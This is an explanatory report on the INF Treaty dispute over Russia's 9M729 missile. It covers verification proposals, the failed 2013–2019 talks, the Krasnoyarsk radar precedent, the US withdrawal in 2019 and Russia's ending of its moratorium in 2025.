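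His precedent was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty went unratified for years because of doubts about whether compliance could be checked, and in 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation. In 1987 the two governments agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment. The next year, American experts measured a Soviet nuclear test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and Soviet experts measured an American one in Nevada.

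The American method used a cable buried near the nuclear device. The explosion's shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the ground, and the speed of the crushing, together with knowledge of the local rock, gave an estimate of the yield. The experiment led to new verification measures, and the United States ratified the treaty on 8 December 1990.

The comparison only partly fits. The experiment succeeded because both sides wanted the treaty to enter into force and had a physical quantity to measure, using a method they could both inspect. It gave both governments a trusted method for later tests. A cable laid in 1988 could not measure earlier explosions, although the results might help experts reinterpret old seismic records. An exhibition of the 9M729 would similarly have revealed the range of the missile on show, but not necessarily the range of those Russia had fired ten years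 earlier.

Meier also favoured a visit but saw more difficulties. American experts might inspect the missile, watch a flight test, or both. The visit could be modelled on the procedure for demonstrating new weapons in the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. But neither the INF Treaty nor any other arms control treaty contained a procedure for jointly establishing a missile's range, and he was unsure how intrusive a visit would have to be. A longer body or a bulge might suggest more range without proving it. He thought the United States might hesitate because a visit that failed to prove a violation would weaken its case. Russia would accept intrusive checks only if the United States did the same, starting with the Romanian site. That site was under NATO command, so the allies would have to be consulted.

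Pavel Podvig thought a visit would make matters worse. Writing shortly before the US-Russian summit in Helsinki in July 2018, he gave three main reasons:

- American experts had already concluded, without seeing the missile, that it could fly beyond 500 km. They were unlikely to change their minds when they saw it, and Russia would go on denying it.
- Range capability was too loosely defined for either side to win the argument on technical grounds.
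- Russia ran a serious risk. It might hand the Americans evidence for their charge, and an admission could also cost it the ordinary Iskander launchers. Podvig believed that Russia had test-fired the 9M729 from one of these, in which case Article VII(8) would have required it to destroy them all.

He thought that a visit could work only if both governments agreed beforehand that Russia would show the missile and the United States would declare itself satisfied, closing the matter. That would have required an American admission of error and trust that the two governments did not have. Otherwise, Russia could admit the violation and give up the disputed missiles and launchers. It could keep the ordinary Iskanders if it could show that the launcher used in the tests was different, even slightly. Under START, a red box attached to the launcher was enough to tell the launchers of two Russian missiles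 apart.

### How much a visit could have measured

Podvig's point about range capability is weaker than it looks because the two governments' claims were far apart. Small assumptions about speed and fuel consumption would decide the answer if one side said 490 km and the other 510 km. But by Hoffmann's figures, a tank for 480 km would need little more than a quarter of the space available for fuel. Experts who could measure the tank could tell a small one from a full-sized one even if their estimates were off by half.

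A stronger objection is that Russia would choose which missile to show. It could build one with a small tank for the inspection, and even a careful measurement would then give a false result. One answer might be the practice at Votkinsk, where the Americans picked which canisters to open. They could likewise have chosen a 9M729 at random from a deployed battalion and measured its tank. A better test would have been for Russia to fly the chosen missile until its engine stopped, while both sides tracked it. That would have directly measured range as the treaty defines it, provided that the missile flew in its normal mode. Missiles with early build dates would have been the most useful to test, since they would also have shown what Russia had built before the accusation.

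Podvig's argument about motives was stronger. A random check would have revealed some technical secrets, but it would have cleared Russia if the missile was legal and proved the American case if it was not. A government that knew its missile could fly 2,000 km had good reason to offer a display but refuse measurements. Refusal does not prove a violation, because Russia may also have wanted to protect the new warhead and guidance system, but Meier was right that it would increase suspicion.

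Podvig assumed Russia had never tested the 9M729 beyond 500 km and had probably not meant to break the treaty. Within months, in November 2018, Coats contradicted this by describing long flights from the test pad. If Coats was right, Russia had more to fear from a visit than Podvig supposed, because measurements of the tank would have agreed with flights the Americans had tracked. The United States also had less need of a visit to convince itself, though it still needed one to convince others.

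### Detecting, deterring and settling

Inspections can help detect a violation, deter one, or settle a charge that a government has already made. Continuing them after 2001 would have helped with each to a different degree.

The United States did not need inspectors to detect the 9M729. According to the Congressional Research Service, it could give Russia the coordinates of the tests by 2017. Meier observes that the treaty's drafters had counted on national technical means to catch violations during flight tests, and that this is apparently what happened. Establishing that Russia meant the missile for use on land took longest. An inspection that happened to find evidence at Volgograd or Sverdlovsk might have shortened that delay, but Russia could have done the work in hundreds of other buildings.

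Deterrence is harder to judge, because nobody can observe the violations that inspections prevent. Continued visits would have complicated the programme by forcing Russia to keep it away from the listed plants. They might have mattered most in the mid-2000s, when the project was small and easy to cancel. But Russia deployed the missile even after the Americans had confronted Moscow, so it was probably not relying on secrecy alone, and a somewhat higher risk of discovery might not have stopped it.

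Inspections could have helped most to settle the charge, but only if inspectors had rights that the 1987 rules did not include. They would have needed to choose a canister, open it and measure the missile's fuel tank, even when the host declared the missile legal. The same right would have helped with Russia's main complaint, since Russian inspectors could have opened canisters in Romania to see whether they held interceptors or Tomahawks. Only repeated visits would have addressed Russia's worry that the Americans could later replace interceptors with Tomahawks.

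The two governments could have created new inspection rights without a new treaty. Article XIII allowed the Special Verification Commission to agree on measures to make the treaty more effective, and the Reagan Library copy of the inspection protocol provides that such changes to the protocol "shall not be deemed amendments to the Treaty". But both sides would have had to consent, and by 2014 each would have been accepting inspections of its own missiles during a dispute about them.

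## Why did the talks of 2013 to 2019 fail?

American and Russian officials talked about the 9M729 for almost six years without agreeing that there was a problem to solve. The United States wanted Russia to admit the violation and destroy the missile. Russia denied the violation and asked for proof, which Washington was reluctant to give because the evidence came from secret intelligence. An admission could also have forced Russia to give up far more than the 9M729, since the treaty's rule on launcher types might have required it to destroy all its Iskander-M launchers.

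### Six meetings in over five years

By early 2019 the U.S. State Department had counted more than 30 contacts with senior Russian officials since May 2013, but only six meetings of experts. Two of the six were sessions of the Special Verification Commission.

| Date | Meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2014 | Experts of the two governments | Russia denied the charge and made its own |
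| 20 April 2015 | Experts of the two governments | No progress |
| 15–16 November 2016 | Special Verification Commission | Both sides raised complaints |
| 12–14 December 2017 | Special Verification Commission | General support for the treaty, no progress on the missile |
| 20–21 June 2018 | Experts of the two governments | Both sides kept their positions |
| 15 January 2019 | Delegations led by Thompson and Ryabkov | The United States rejected Russia's offers |

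The longest gap in the talks, 19 months from April 2015, came as Russia was apparently preparing to deploy the missile. Russia had completed its flight tests by 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service, reports in October 2016 indicated that the Obama administration thought Russia was making more missiles than a test programme needed. Russia apparently deployed the first of them that December, a month after the commission met. From then on, the Americans were asking Russia to give up a weapon already in service.

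### What Washington told Moscow

A government that bases an accusation on secret intelligence has to decide how much of it to reveal. Dates and coordinates show which flights it tracked, and explaining how it knows that two flights used the same missile might expose an intercepted signal or an informant. Pifer and Meier (2018), in *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?*, attributed the lack of public detail to the wish to protect "sources and methods". Coats thought Russia kept demanding more information in order to learn how the United States had detected the violation.

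The State Department says Russia had received the chassis designation, the company names and the test history by 2017. It says it also gave Russia the American finding on the missile's range and, eventually, the name 9M729. It did not say when it handed over each item. According to Defense Daily, Thompson said in January 2019 that the Americans had repeatedly shown Russia the test dates.

Russia's early complaints are hard to judge without dates for these disclosures. Podvig wrote in July 2018 that the Obama administration had made a serious mistake by withholding the details of the charge and insisting that Russia admit the violation before any discussion could begin. If the department's account is accurate, the criticism about withholding details no longer applied by 2017. It may still be fair for 2013 and 2014, when Russia first said that it had been given nothing to investigate.

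Russia's later conduct makes the complaint less convincing. *Russia's Alleged Nuclear Missile Treaty Violation* (Bodner, 2017) reported that on 15 February 2017 the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said nobody had formally notified Russia of any problem with its compliance. Yet the commission had met about this problem three months earlier. After November 2017 Russia also knew which missile the Americans meant, but according to Coats it still refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher. By then the Americans had supplied the launcher's coordinates, so Russia could have said which missile it fired from there.

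Washington's secrecy hurt its case more with people outside the two governments. Pyotr Topychkanov, then at the Carnegie Moscow Center, told Bodner that Kapustin Yar was a difficult place to test intermediate-range missiles in secret, because Russia would have to arrange the flights with a Central Asian country. This objection is weaker for cruise missiles than for ballistic missiles, because cruise missiles can turn and so cover a long distance over a smaller area. But Washington could have answered it fully only by releasing the flight paths, which it kept classified.

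The NATO allies were also slow to endorse the American finding. In December 2017 they said that a Russian missile raised "serious concerns", but not that it broke the treaty. Pifer and Meier thought this frustrated American officials and advised them to give the allies more specific intelligence. In July 2018 the allies went further and said that, in the absence of a credible Russian answer, a violation was "the most plausible assessment". They fully backed the finding on 4 December 2018, days after Coats publicly explained the two kinds of test.

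The timing suggests that fuller disclosure helped unite the allies, though they also had another reason to unite. Trump had announced in October that he would leave the treaty, and they wanted him to wait. The Moscow Times' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018), a Reuters report, reported that they persuaded Pompeo to give Russia 60 days while unanimously supporting the American charge.

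### A commission that could not rule

The Special Verification Commission had once worked well. It first met in Geneva within days of the treaty's entry into force. At its 21st session, in November 1998, the five parties signed seven agreements on implementing the treaty. A joint statement quoted by the Acronym Institute partly credited diplomats' advance work for the agreements. The commission was therefore a good place to write down solutions that the governments already wanted.

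The Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for compliance disputes, met in October 2003, after the inspections had ended, and did not meet again for 13 years. The United States did not call for a session until October 2016, more than two years after it had publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, reported the request. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also attended the sessions of 2016 and 2017. In December 2017 the participants agreed that the treaty still played an important role in international security and that they would work to preserve it. Topychkanov and Davis count 31 meetings in total, the last on 14 December 2017.

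The commission could discuss the charge but had no power to decide it, so a Russian denial was enough to stop it.

It could still have done useful technical work. Besides arranging the exhibition of the missile that Pifer had proposed, he and Meier suggested several tasks for it:

- adapt the treaty's destruction procedures, which the negotiators had written for the missiles of 1987, to the 9M729 and its launcher;
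- write clearer wording to separate target missiles and armed drones from banned missiles;
- settle on a visible difference between the Mk 41 launchers on land and those on ships.

The Carnegie Moscow Center proposed that a special group of experts from the two countries review all the claims, on condition of a political commitment to resolve them. Every such proposal was difficult because it needed that commitment. Experts from the two governments met in 2014, 2015 and 2018, but none of their meetings changed either government's position. Topychkanov, Kile and Davis report in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament* that Ryabkov said after the June 2018 meeting that the dialogue was becoming more "professional and serious". Trump and Putin then met in Helsinki on 16 July, and Putin told reporters that they had agreed to work together on the treaty, but nothing followed.

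### The price of an admission

The United States demanded that Russia destroy all its 9M729 missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment, and let it verify the destruction. Article IV supported this demand. In the Reagan Library's text of the treaty, it required each party to eliminate such missiles and launchers so that it possessed none "thereafter".

For a few weeks Washington seemed willing to accept something less than scrapping the missile. On 6 December 2018 Thompson told reporters that Russia could scrap the missile and launcher or "change the system where it doesn't exceed the range", if others could verify the change. By 24 January she had ruled this out. "There's no way to alter it," she said, and no way to adjust the fuel either. She did not explain publicly why she had changed her mind.

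The harder position fits the treaty better, because the ban covered the whole type and an altered missile would have had to qualify as a new type. A limit that depended on fuel would also have been hard to police. Podvig repeated a Russian colleague's joke that the amount of fuel would determine which treaty the missile complied with. But when Washington withdrew the option of altering the missile, it removed the only remedy that would have let Russia keep some version of it.

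Russia could probably have tolerated destroying the 9M729 alone. In mid-2018, Podvig thought it had deployed only about two battalions. In January 2019, Thompson put the number at three, according to Defense Daily, or five, according to Seapower, though both were reporting on the same breakfast with journalists.

The launchers were the larger problem. If Podvig was right that Russia had once tested the 9M729 from a standard Iskander-M vehicle, then under Article VII(8) Russia would have had to destroy every vehicle of that type, even though the launcher built for the missile was reportedly larger. Much of its army's missile force depended on those vehicles. Jeffrey Lewis called this a "treaty compliance nightmare" on Twitter in early 2017.

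It is still unclear whether such a test took place. Pifer and Meier wrote that the 9M729 reportedly used a different launcher from the Iskander-K, the version that carries cruise missiles. Defense Daily reported that the missile used the Iskander launcher and that Russia would have to destroy it. The State Department's 2019 report stated that the ban covered every launcher of any type that had contained, fired or been tested with the missile, but did not say whether the ordinary Iskander was one of them. From this wording, Russian officials could not tell whether the American demand covered a few dozen vehicles or all of them.

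The rule discouraged each side from running even one improper test, but it also made admitting such a test much more damaging. The two governments could have softened this effect by agreeing on a visible difference between the test vehicle and the others, as Podvig suggested, but Russia would have had to admit the test before it could negotiate the consequences.

### The last offers

On 14 December 2018, ten days into Pompeo's 60-day deadline, a Russian Foreign Ministry official suggested that Russia was ready to discuss mutual inspections. Russia also sought support at the UN, but a week later the General Assembly voted down a Russian resolution on the treaty by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions.

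Thompson and Ryabkov met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports summarised by the Congressional Research Service, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that the missile could not fly to a banned range if the United States demonstrated that it could not convert the Mk 41 launchers in Romania to fire banned cruise missiles. The Americans refused and gave Russia a written list of steps for returning to compliance. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Rejects Russian Offer to Save INF Missile Treaty* (2019), another Reuters report, gave lack of proper verification as the American reason.

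The two delegations described the day differently. Ryabkov complained that the Americans had come only to read out prepared statements, according to Army Recognition's *Russia rejects U.S. demands on 9M729 Iskander cruise missile* (2019). Thompson thought the Russians had been professional, without their usual "bluster", and had brought the right people but offered nothing new. By both accounts, neither side had come to change its position.

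Thompson also rejected a test flight, even with American observers present, although it might have met her objection to a mere display. She said the Russians would control the result, because in such a test you "select the missile and you select the fuel". She was right about the test on offer, since a missile with a partly filled tank would come down early and observers on the ground could not tell why.

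The United States could have proposed that its own experts choose the missile and watch the crew fuel it, but the accounts of Geneva by the Congressional Research Service, Defense Daily and Seapower mention no such proposal. The State Department's reasoning suggests why. It considered the question of range settled, because it had already tracked the 9M729 flying too far, and a new demonstration "could in no way account for" those flights. Washington therefore wanted Russia to accept this finding, not re-examine it as Moscow was offering to do. The Americans also considered their own launchers legal, and may not have wanted to treat the two complaints as equal by agreeing to the exchange.

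Even so, the Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Crisis* called the Russian offer to exhibit the missile a useful first step. By turning it down without asking for a better test, the United States gave up a chance to make Russia either accept real measurements or refuse them in public. Russia might well have refused, but an American offer to choose which missile to measure would have been hard to dismiss as an ultimatum.

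Thompson and Ryabkov met again in Beijing on 31 January. The talks continued after both governments had suspended the treaty, because the United States could still revoke its notice of withdrawal. The two countries' most senior generals met in Vienna on 4 March, the day Putin signed the order suspending Russian compliance. Pompeo saw Putin in Sochi in mid-May, and Thompson and Ryabkov met in Prague on 12 June. None of these meetings made progress.

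### Why Russia built the missile

Coats assessed that Russia had deliberately breached the treaty in secret to build a force of missiles that could threaten Europe while the United States remained bound by it. This would explain why Russia did not simply withdraw on six months' notice, which would have freed both sides. The State Department also cited a record of Russian complaints about the treaty. In February 2007, for example, the Chief of the General Staff, Yuriy Baluyevskiy, said publicly that there was already persuasive evidence of the need to withdraw.

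As far as Podvig knew, nobody in Russia had consciously decided to break the treaty. He thought Russia had "stumbled" into the crisis through poor oversight of its arms industry and too much confidence that it could defend its case. In his view, the Iskander problem had made it too risky to admit anything by the time the accusation came. He had told Bodner in 2017 that legal oversight "has never been a strength of the Russian military". He also argued that Republican pressure had pushed the Obama administration into handling the matter badly.

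This account is hard to reconcile with the long flights that Coats described. If they took place, somebody in Russia chose a fixed launcher for an army missile, then kept the flights from the truck short. That looks like planning by people who knew the rules. They may have wrongly persuaded themselves that each flight was legal on its own, rather than planned to cheat, but no public evidence supports this. Thompson denied that overzealous developers were responsible and said that such decisions go up the chain of command, but she offered no evidence either.

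Russia's behaviour after 2013 is more telling, because by then it knew about the American objection. Carnegie Endowment (2019) argued that going on to deploy the missile showed that the violation "was no mere oversight". Even if the violation began as a mistake in the design bureau in the 2000s, Russia could have denied everything and quietly stopped production, which would have kept its Iskanders safe. It chose instead to keep the missile and form more battalions.

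Podvig's point about what Russia would lose by backing down holds whether Russia violated the treaty deliberately or by mistake, because admitting the violation would have meant losing the same launchers in either case. The Iskander problem therefore helps explain why Russia kept denying the charge after the name and the coordinates had been disclosed.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Moscow had denied breaching an arms control treaty before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let the Soviet Union and the United States build early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help direct interceptors, which the treaty strictly limited, against incoming warheads. The Soviet Union built a large radar inland near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and claimed it was for tracking objects in space.

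*Krasnoyarsk* (Krepon, 2019) recounts the Soviet decision to build the radar at Krasnoyarsk, drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. The military needed to cover attack routes from the north-east. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had a brutal climate and nothing to support construction, so the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk because it was cheaper. They had a cover story ready that was not entirely false. According to the two experts, nobody imagined how much political trouble the radar would cause.

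The Reagan administration gave the radar a central place in its list of Soviet violations, and prominent American supporters of arms control agreed that it broke the treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev first proposed having an international staff run it to show that it did not direct interceptors. Then in September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar, and that the Soviet Union had put it there for convenience and to save money and would take it down.

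In an assessment he calls speculative, Krepon sees the 9M729 as a repeat of an earlier episode. He guesses that the Russian General Staff, like the Soviet one, resented losing the missiles Gorbachev had given up and wanted them back, and that Putin agreed. If so, Russia's claim that the 9M729 had a short range was a new cover story, and it convinced Washington no more than the old one had.

The comparison supports part of his argument. It shows that Moscow had knowingly broken an arms treaty before and prepared a false explanation in advance, so Coats's account of the 9M729 is consistent with its past conduct. The comparison is weaker evidence of motive. American hardliners had taken the radar as proof that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war, but the real reason was the cost of building in the Arctic. Their mistake about the purpose of the breach is a reason for caution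 about Coats's explanation too.

The radar dispute also had three advantages that the later talks lacked. Satellites could see the radar's location and orientation, so the Americans could prove their case without revealing a secret source. The remedy was to tear down one installation, and it did not require a rule banning every similar radar in the country. And Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons badly enough to agree to that, whereas in January 2019 the United States was offering Putin only the survival of a treaty that his own officials had been trying to leave since 2004.

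## Why did the United States withdraw, and what followed?

The United States left the INF Treaty because it had concluded that Russia was breaking the agreement. It also complained that China had never joined. Most American critics of the decision agreed that Russia was cheating, but they expected withdrawal to help Moscow more than Washington. No agreement replaced the treaty. Russia declared a moratorium on deploying missiles of the banned ranges, but NATO dismissed it. Each side offered inspections that never took place. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025.

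### From announcement to exit

President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that he would "terminate" the treaty. Several NATO allies complained that he had not consulted them, and the European Union urged Washington to "consider the consequences", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. INF Treaty Termination Strategy Falls Short* (2018). The administration had reportedly planned to suspend the treaty and give notice of withdrawal on 4 December. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, met Trump at a summit in Argentina the Saturday before, and he agreed to wait two months.

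On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in "material breach" and gave it 60 days to comply. He said the United States would hold off testing and deploying new missiles during that period, The Moscow Times reported.

The administration did not expect the extra time to change anything. Two days after Pompeo spoke, Jon Huntsman, the US ambassador in Moscow, told reporters that Washington was "moving ahead with implementing the President's October 20 decision". He added that nobody had any reason to believe Russia would return to compliance, according to the US State Department's transcript, *Briefing on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF)* (2018). He rejected the word "ultimatum", saying that two administrations had been raising the issue for five years.

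On 1 February 2019 Trump announced that the United States would suspend its obligations and begin to withdraw, and the State Department did both the next day. It told Russia that the treaty would end in six months unless Russia eliminated every 9M729, its launchers and associated equipment. Putin suspended Russian participation the same day and promised a "symmetrical" response. He also backed work on a land-based hypersonic missile of intermediate range, though he said Russia should not be drawn into an expensive arms race. Neither government changed course, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

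### What "material breach" means

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is the usual statement of the law on broken treaties. The text reproduced by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO) defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not allow or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the treaty. A late exchange of data would probably not qualify, but possessing a banned missile would, because the INF Treaty existed to abolish such missiles.

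If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. The rules are narrower for a treaty with several parties, and the INF Treaty gained parties when the Soviet Union broke up. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), a note published for the American Society of International Law, quotes the two rules that might apply. A party "specially affected" by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any innocent party may suspend its own performance if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The second rule suits arms control better, because a country cannot build a banned missile in response to Russia's breach and still comply with the treaty towards other parties such as Kazakhstan.

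The United States has never ratified the convention, and the State Department instead invoked "customary international law", the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. Many lawyers regard Article 60 as largely a statement of those rules.

Suspension and withdrawal had different legal grounds. Suspension took effect at once, but it was lawful only if Russia had committed a material breach. Andrea Thompson explained that it would free the United States from implementing the treaty while the treaty itself remained in force. Withdrawal under Article XV took six months, but it required only that Washington judge its "supreme interests" to be in danger. If the 9M729 had been legal, the American suspension would itself have been a breach, though the withdrawal would probably still have been valid. This mattered little in practice, because the United States did not fly a land-based missile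 to a banned range until 16 days after the treaty ended.

### The case for leaving

Trump's main argument was that a treaty that only one party obeyed restrained only that party. "We cannot be the only country in the world unilaterally bound by this treaty," he said on 1 February. A White House fact sheet from that time said that nearly six years of diplomacy had failed and that violations "must have consequences". Thompson similarly argued that other governments would not take future agreements seriously if Washington tolerated cheating on this one.

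The other argument concerned China. According to the fact sheet, China and Iran, which were not parties to the treaty, each had more than 1,000 missiles of the ranges it banned. PBS reported that American officials feared China was gaining a significant military advantage in Asia. The balance had changed greatly since 1987. In *The INF Treaty*, Anderson and Nelson (2019) note that unclassified studies in the late 1980s counted only eight states able to build missiles with ranges above 300 km mostly by themselves. They thought the treaty's rigidity might play a key part in its end, and advised future negotiators to include better ways to review treaties and settle disputes.

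Russia shared the worry, which had led it to propose extending the ban to other countries, but the proposal failed. China refused to join. On the day the United States gave notice, China's foreign ministry said the country opposed the "multilateralization" of the treaty and wanted the existing parties to keep to it.

The formal notice cited "extraordinary events" arising from Russia's non-compliance, not China's missiles. Washington had also promised to stay in the treaty if Russia destroyed the 9M729, which would have left China's missiles as unrestricted as before. Either China was a secondary reason for withdrawing, or officials made the promise knowing that they would not have to keep it. Huntsman's remarks fit the second explanation but do not rule out the first.

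The US Army first sent its new Typhon launcher abroad in 2024, to the Philippines, which suggests that the concern about Asia was genuine.

### The case against

In reactions collected for the Arms Control Association (Taheran, 2019), several members of Congress who had no doubt that Russia had cheated criticized the withdrawal. Representative Jim Cooper, a Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on strategic forces, compared Trump to a teacher who catches a student cheating and decides that the test no longer counts. Cooper wanted the United States to rally NATO against Russia instead. Adam Smith, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said Trump was handing Putin a "free pass". They had a point, since Russia no longer had to deny or explain away this type of missile and could openly build any number of them.

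Some critics also feared that Washington would take the blame for a treaty that Moscow had broken. Moscow and Beijing did blame Washington, but they would probably have done so anyway. European opinion mattered more. In October 2018 the EU directed its warnings at the United States, but by February 2019 NATO was saying that Russia would bear "sole responsibility" if the treaty ended. The 60-day delay that Merkel obtained and the fuller intelligence that Washington released in November seem to have helped shift opinion. The worry was therefore reasonable when Trump announced his plan to withdraw, but it had much less basis by the time he gave notice.

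The complaint that the United States had nothing ready to replace the treaty has held up better, at least for Europe. On the day of Pompeo's deadline, Daryl Kimball and Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association argued that the United States had no military need for a new missile on European soil, because aircraft and ships could already threaten the same Russian targets. A new missile might take years to develop, and no European country had agreed to host one. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump's first defence secretary, James Mattis, told the Senate in early 2017 that the violation did not give Russia a "significant military advantage". By October 2018 he thought the United States would have to match Russia's capabilities if Russia did not comply.

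Supporters of withdrawal answered that the treaty had prevented a replacement. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, wanted Congress to pay for a new generation of land-based missiles now that the ban had ended. The Pentagon flew an existing cruise missile within weeks of the treaty's end, but the first Typhon went abroad almost five years later, and at the end of 2026 the American missiles once planned for Germany have still not arrived. Kimball and Reif were writing about Europe, however, and their argument has little bearing on Asia, where China had built up its missiles without any treaty limit.

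The hardest objection to settle is that Washington withdrew before trying everything else. In December 2017 the Trump administration adopted a strategy that combined talks, economic measures against the missile's developers and research on American missiles within the treaty's limits. Trump announced the withdrawal ten months later. By Kimball and Reif's count, American and Russian officials had met only twice at working level since he took office. They pointed out that Ronald Reagan kept observing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty during the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which diplomacy eventually settled.

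The Republican senators James Inhofe and Jim Risch replied that the United States had pursued dialogue for nearly six years under presidents of both parties. Ten months was too short to judge the new strategy, and American missile research had hardly begun to put pressure on Moscow. But the critics did not identify anything Putin would have given up the 9M729 to get. As a fallback, Kimball and Reif proposed that both countries pledge not to be the first to deploy intermediate-range missiles in or within range of NATO Europe. Washington could hardly have accepted this, since it believed Russia had already deployed such missiles.

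### What the allies wanted

NATO's European members agreed that Russia had broken the treaty, though many still wanted to keep it. Their statement of 4 December 2018 endorsed the American finding of a material breach but did not mention Pompeo's deadline. NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2019), issued on 1 February, went further, saying the allies "fully support" the American action and urging Russia to use the remaining six months to comply.

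Individual governments sounded less satisfied. Germany and France both promised to use the six months for more talks. Merkel told the Munich Security Conference two weeks later that the end of the treaty was "unavoidable" after years of Russian violations. She added that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty made essentially for Europe, "and we are left sitting there". The foreign minister of Austria, which is not in NATO, blamed a lack of trust on both sides.

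Most of all, the allies wanted to avoid a repeat of the 1980s. In December 2018, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium were already worried about new American missiles. Poland's foreign minister, Jacek Czaputowicz, supported withdrawal but said his country was "definitely even against" missiles on its soil unless the whole alliance decided on them. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, repeatedly ruled out new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, and in June 2019 the defence ministers chose to consider exercises, surveillance, air and missile defence and conventional weapons instead. Two years later, Gould (2021) reported in *NATO members set to say they won't deploy land-based nukes in Europe* that the allies were preparing to make their opposition to new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe official.

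### New missiles and a moratorium

In December 2019 the United States tested a land-based intermediate-range ballistic missile. Putin said this test and the one in August confirmed that Washington had been working on banned weapons. According to Arms Control Association's *Russia Warns Time Running Out for New START*, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that the December missile used technology from the targets fired in US missile defence tests. He called this "direct proof" of Russia's old complaint about those targets. If he was right about the technology, the test showed that a target could quickly be turned into a weapon, but not that the targets had broken the treaty's rules on research rockets.

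The US defence secretary, Mark Esper, wanted to put conventional missiles of this class in Europe and Asia, but few governments were keen to host them. Three days after the treaty ended, the Australian defence minister said Washington had not asked Australia to host any, and South Korea's defence ministry said it had no plan to accept them.

In 2019, Putin offered a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in "any given region" until American ones appeared there, and he invited the United States to do the same. The United States and NATO rejected the offer almost immediately because Russia had already deployed the 9M729 (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that year that Washington was telling its allies of four 9M729 battalions, and later analysis by the Federation of American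 Scientists suggested a possible fifth.

The United States and Russia still disagreed about the range of the 9M729, the dispute that had ended the treaty, so outsiders could not tell whether Russia was keeping its moratorium. If the missile could fly only 480 km, as Russia maintained, the moratorium did not cover it. If it could fly 2,000 km, Russia had already deployed a prohibited missile when it announced the moratorium.

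Russia revised the offer in December 2021, two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Under the new terms, neither country would deploy the missiles outside its own territory, or anywhere inside it from which they could strike the other. The limits were the same for both countries but favoured Russia because of geography. The United States would have had to keep its missiles out of Europe, while Russia could have kept 9M729s near Moscow, within range of Berlin but not of the United States.

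### Three offers of mutual checks

The governments came closest to agreeing on an inspection in the proposals below. All of these paired Russian missiles with the American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland, and none led to a visit.

| Offer | Russia would show | The United States would show |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, January 2019 | The 9M729, and that it could not fly to a banned range | That the launchers in Romania could not be converted for banned missiles |
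| Russia, October 2020 | That there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad | That the sites in Romania and Poland could not fire offensive missiles |
| United States, January 2022 | Two of its missile bases | That there were no Tomahawks at the sites in Romania and Poland |

The 2020 offer was easier to verify than the 2019 one. Inspectors in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, would only have had to look for the missile, not measure its fuel tank, because its range would no longer have mattered. But they would have checked only a small part of Russia, and a missile with a range of 2,000 km can hit most of the same targets from hundreds of kilometres further east. Its absence from Kaliningrad would therefore have reassured the allies only if they believed Russia's figure for the range.

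In January 2022 the United States proposed an exchange much like the one it had refused three years earlier. In its written reply to Russia's demands, it offered to show that the two sites held no Tomahawk cruise missiles in return for access to two Russian bases. It also said it was willing to discuss limits on land-based missiles of these ranges. Washington had good reason to change its position. In 2019 it was asking Russia to destroy the 9M729 under a treaty still in force, and a joint demonstration might have suggested that the violation was open to debate. That concern no longer applied in 2022 because the treaty had ended.

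Even so, Putin had asked for confirmation that the launchers could not fire offensive missiles, while the United States offered to show that no such missiles were there. The absence of missiles is easier to verify, but the assurance lasts only as long as the inspectors stay. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States broke off the talks in which the two sides might have worked out the details.

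### The end of the moratorium

American launchers began to appear in the regions Putin had named in his conditions. In September 2023 the US Navy took the Mk 70, a containerised relative of the Mk 41 launcher, to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise. In 2024 the Army deployed the Typhon, which fires Tomahawks from a variant of the Mk 41, in the Philippines. Australia's minister had dismissed the idea of such missiles in 2019, but in July 2025 the Typhon took part in exercises in Australia, where the longer-range hypersonic missile Dark Eagle also made its first foreign deployment.

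In July 2024 the United States announced "episodic deployments" of long-range weapons in Germany from 2026. Putin threatened to drop Russia's moratorium in response, according to Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025).

On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that the conditions for Russia's moratorium had disappeared and that Western missiles posed a direct threat to the country, as TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium* reported. The ministry specifically cited the plan to station Typhon and Dark Eagle in Germany, according to the agency report in Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025).

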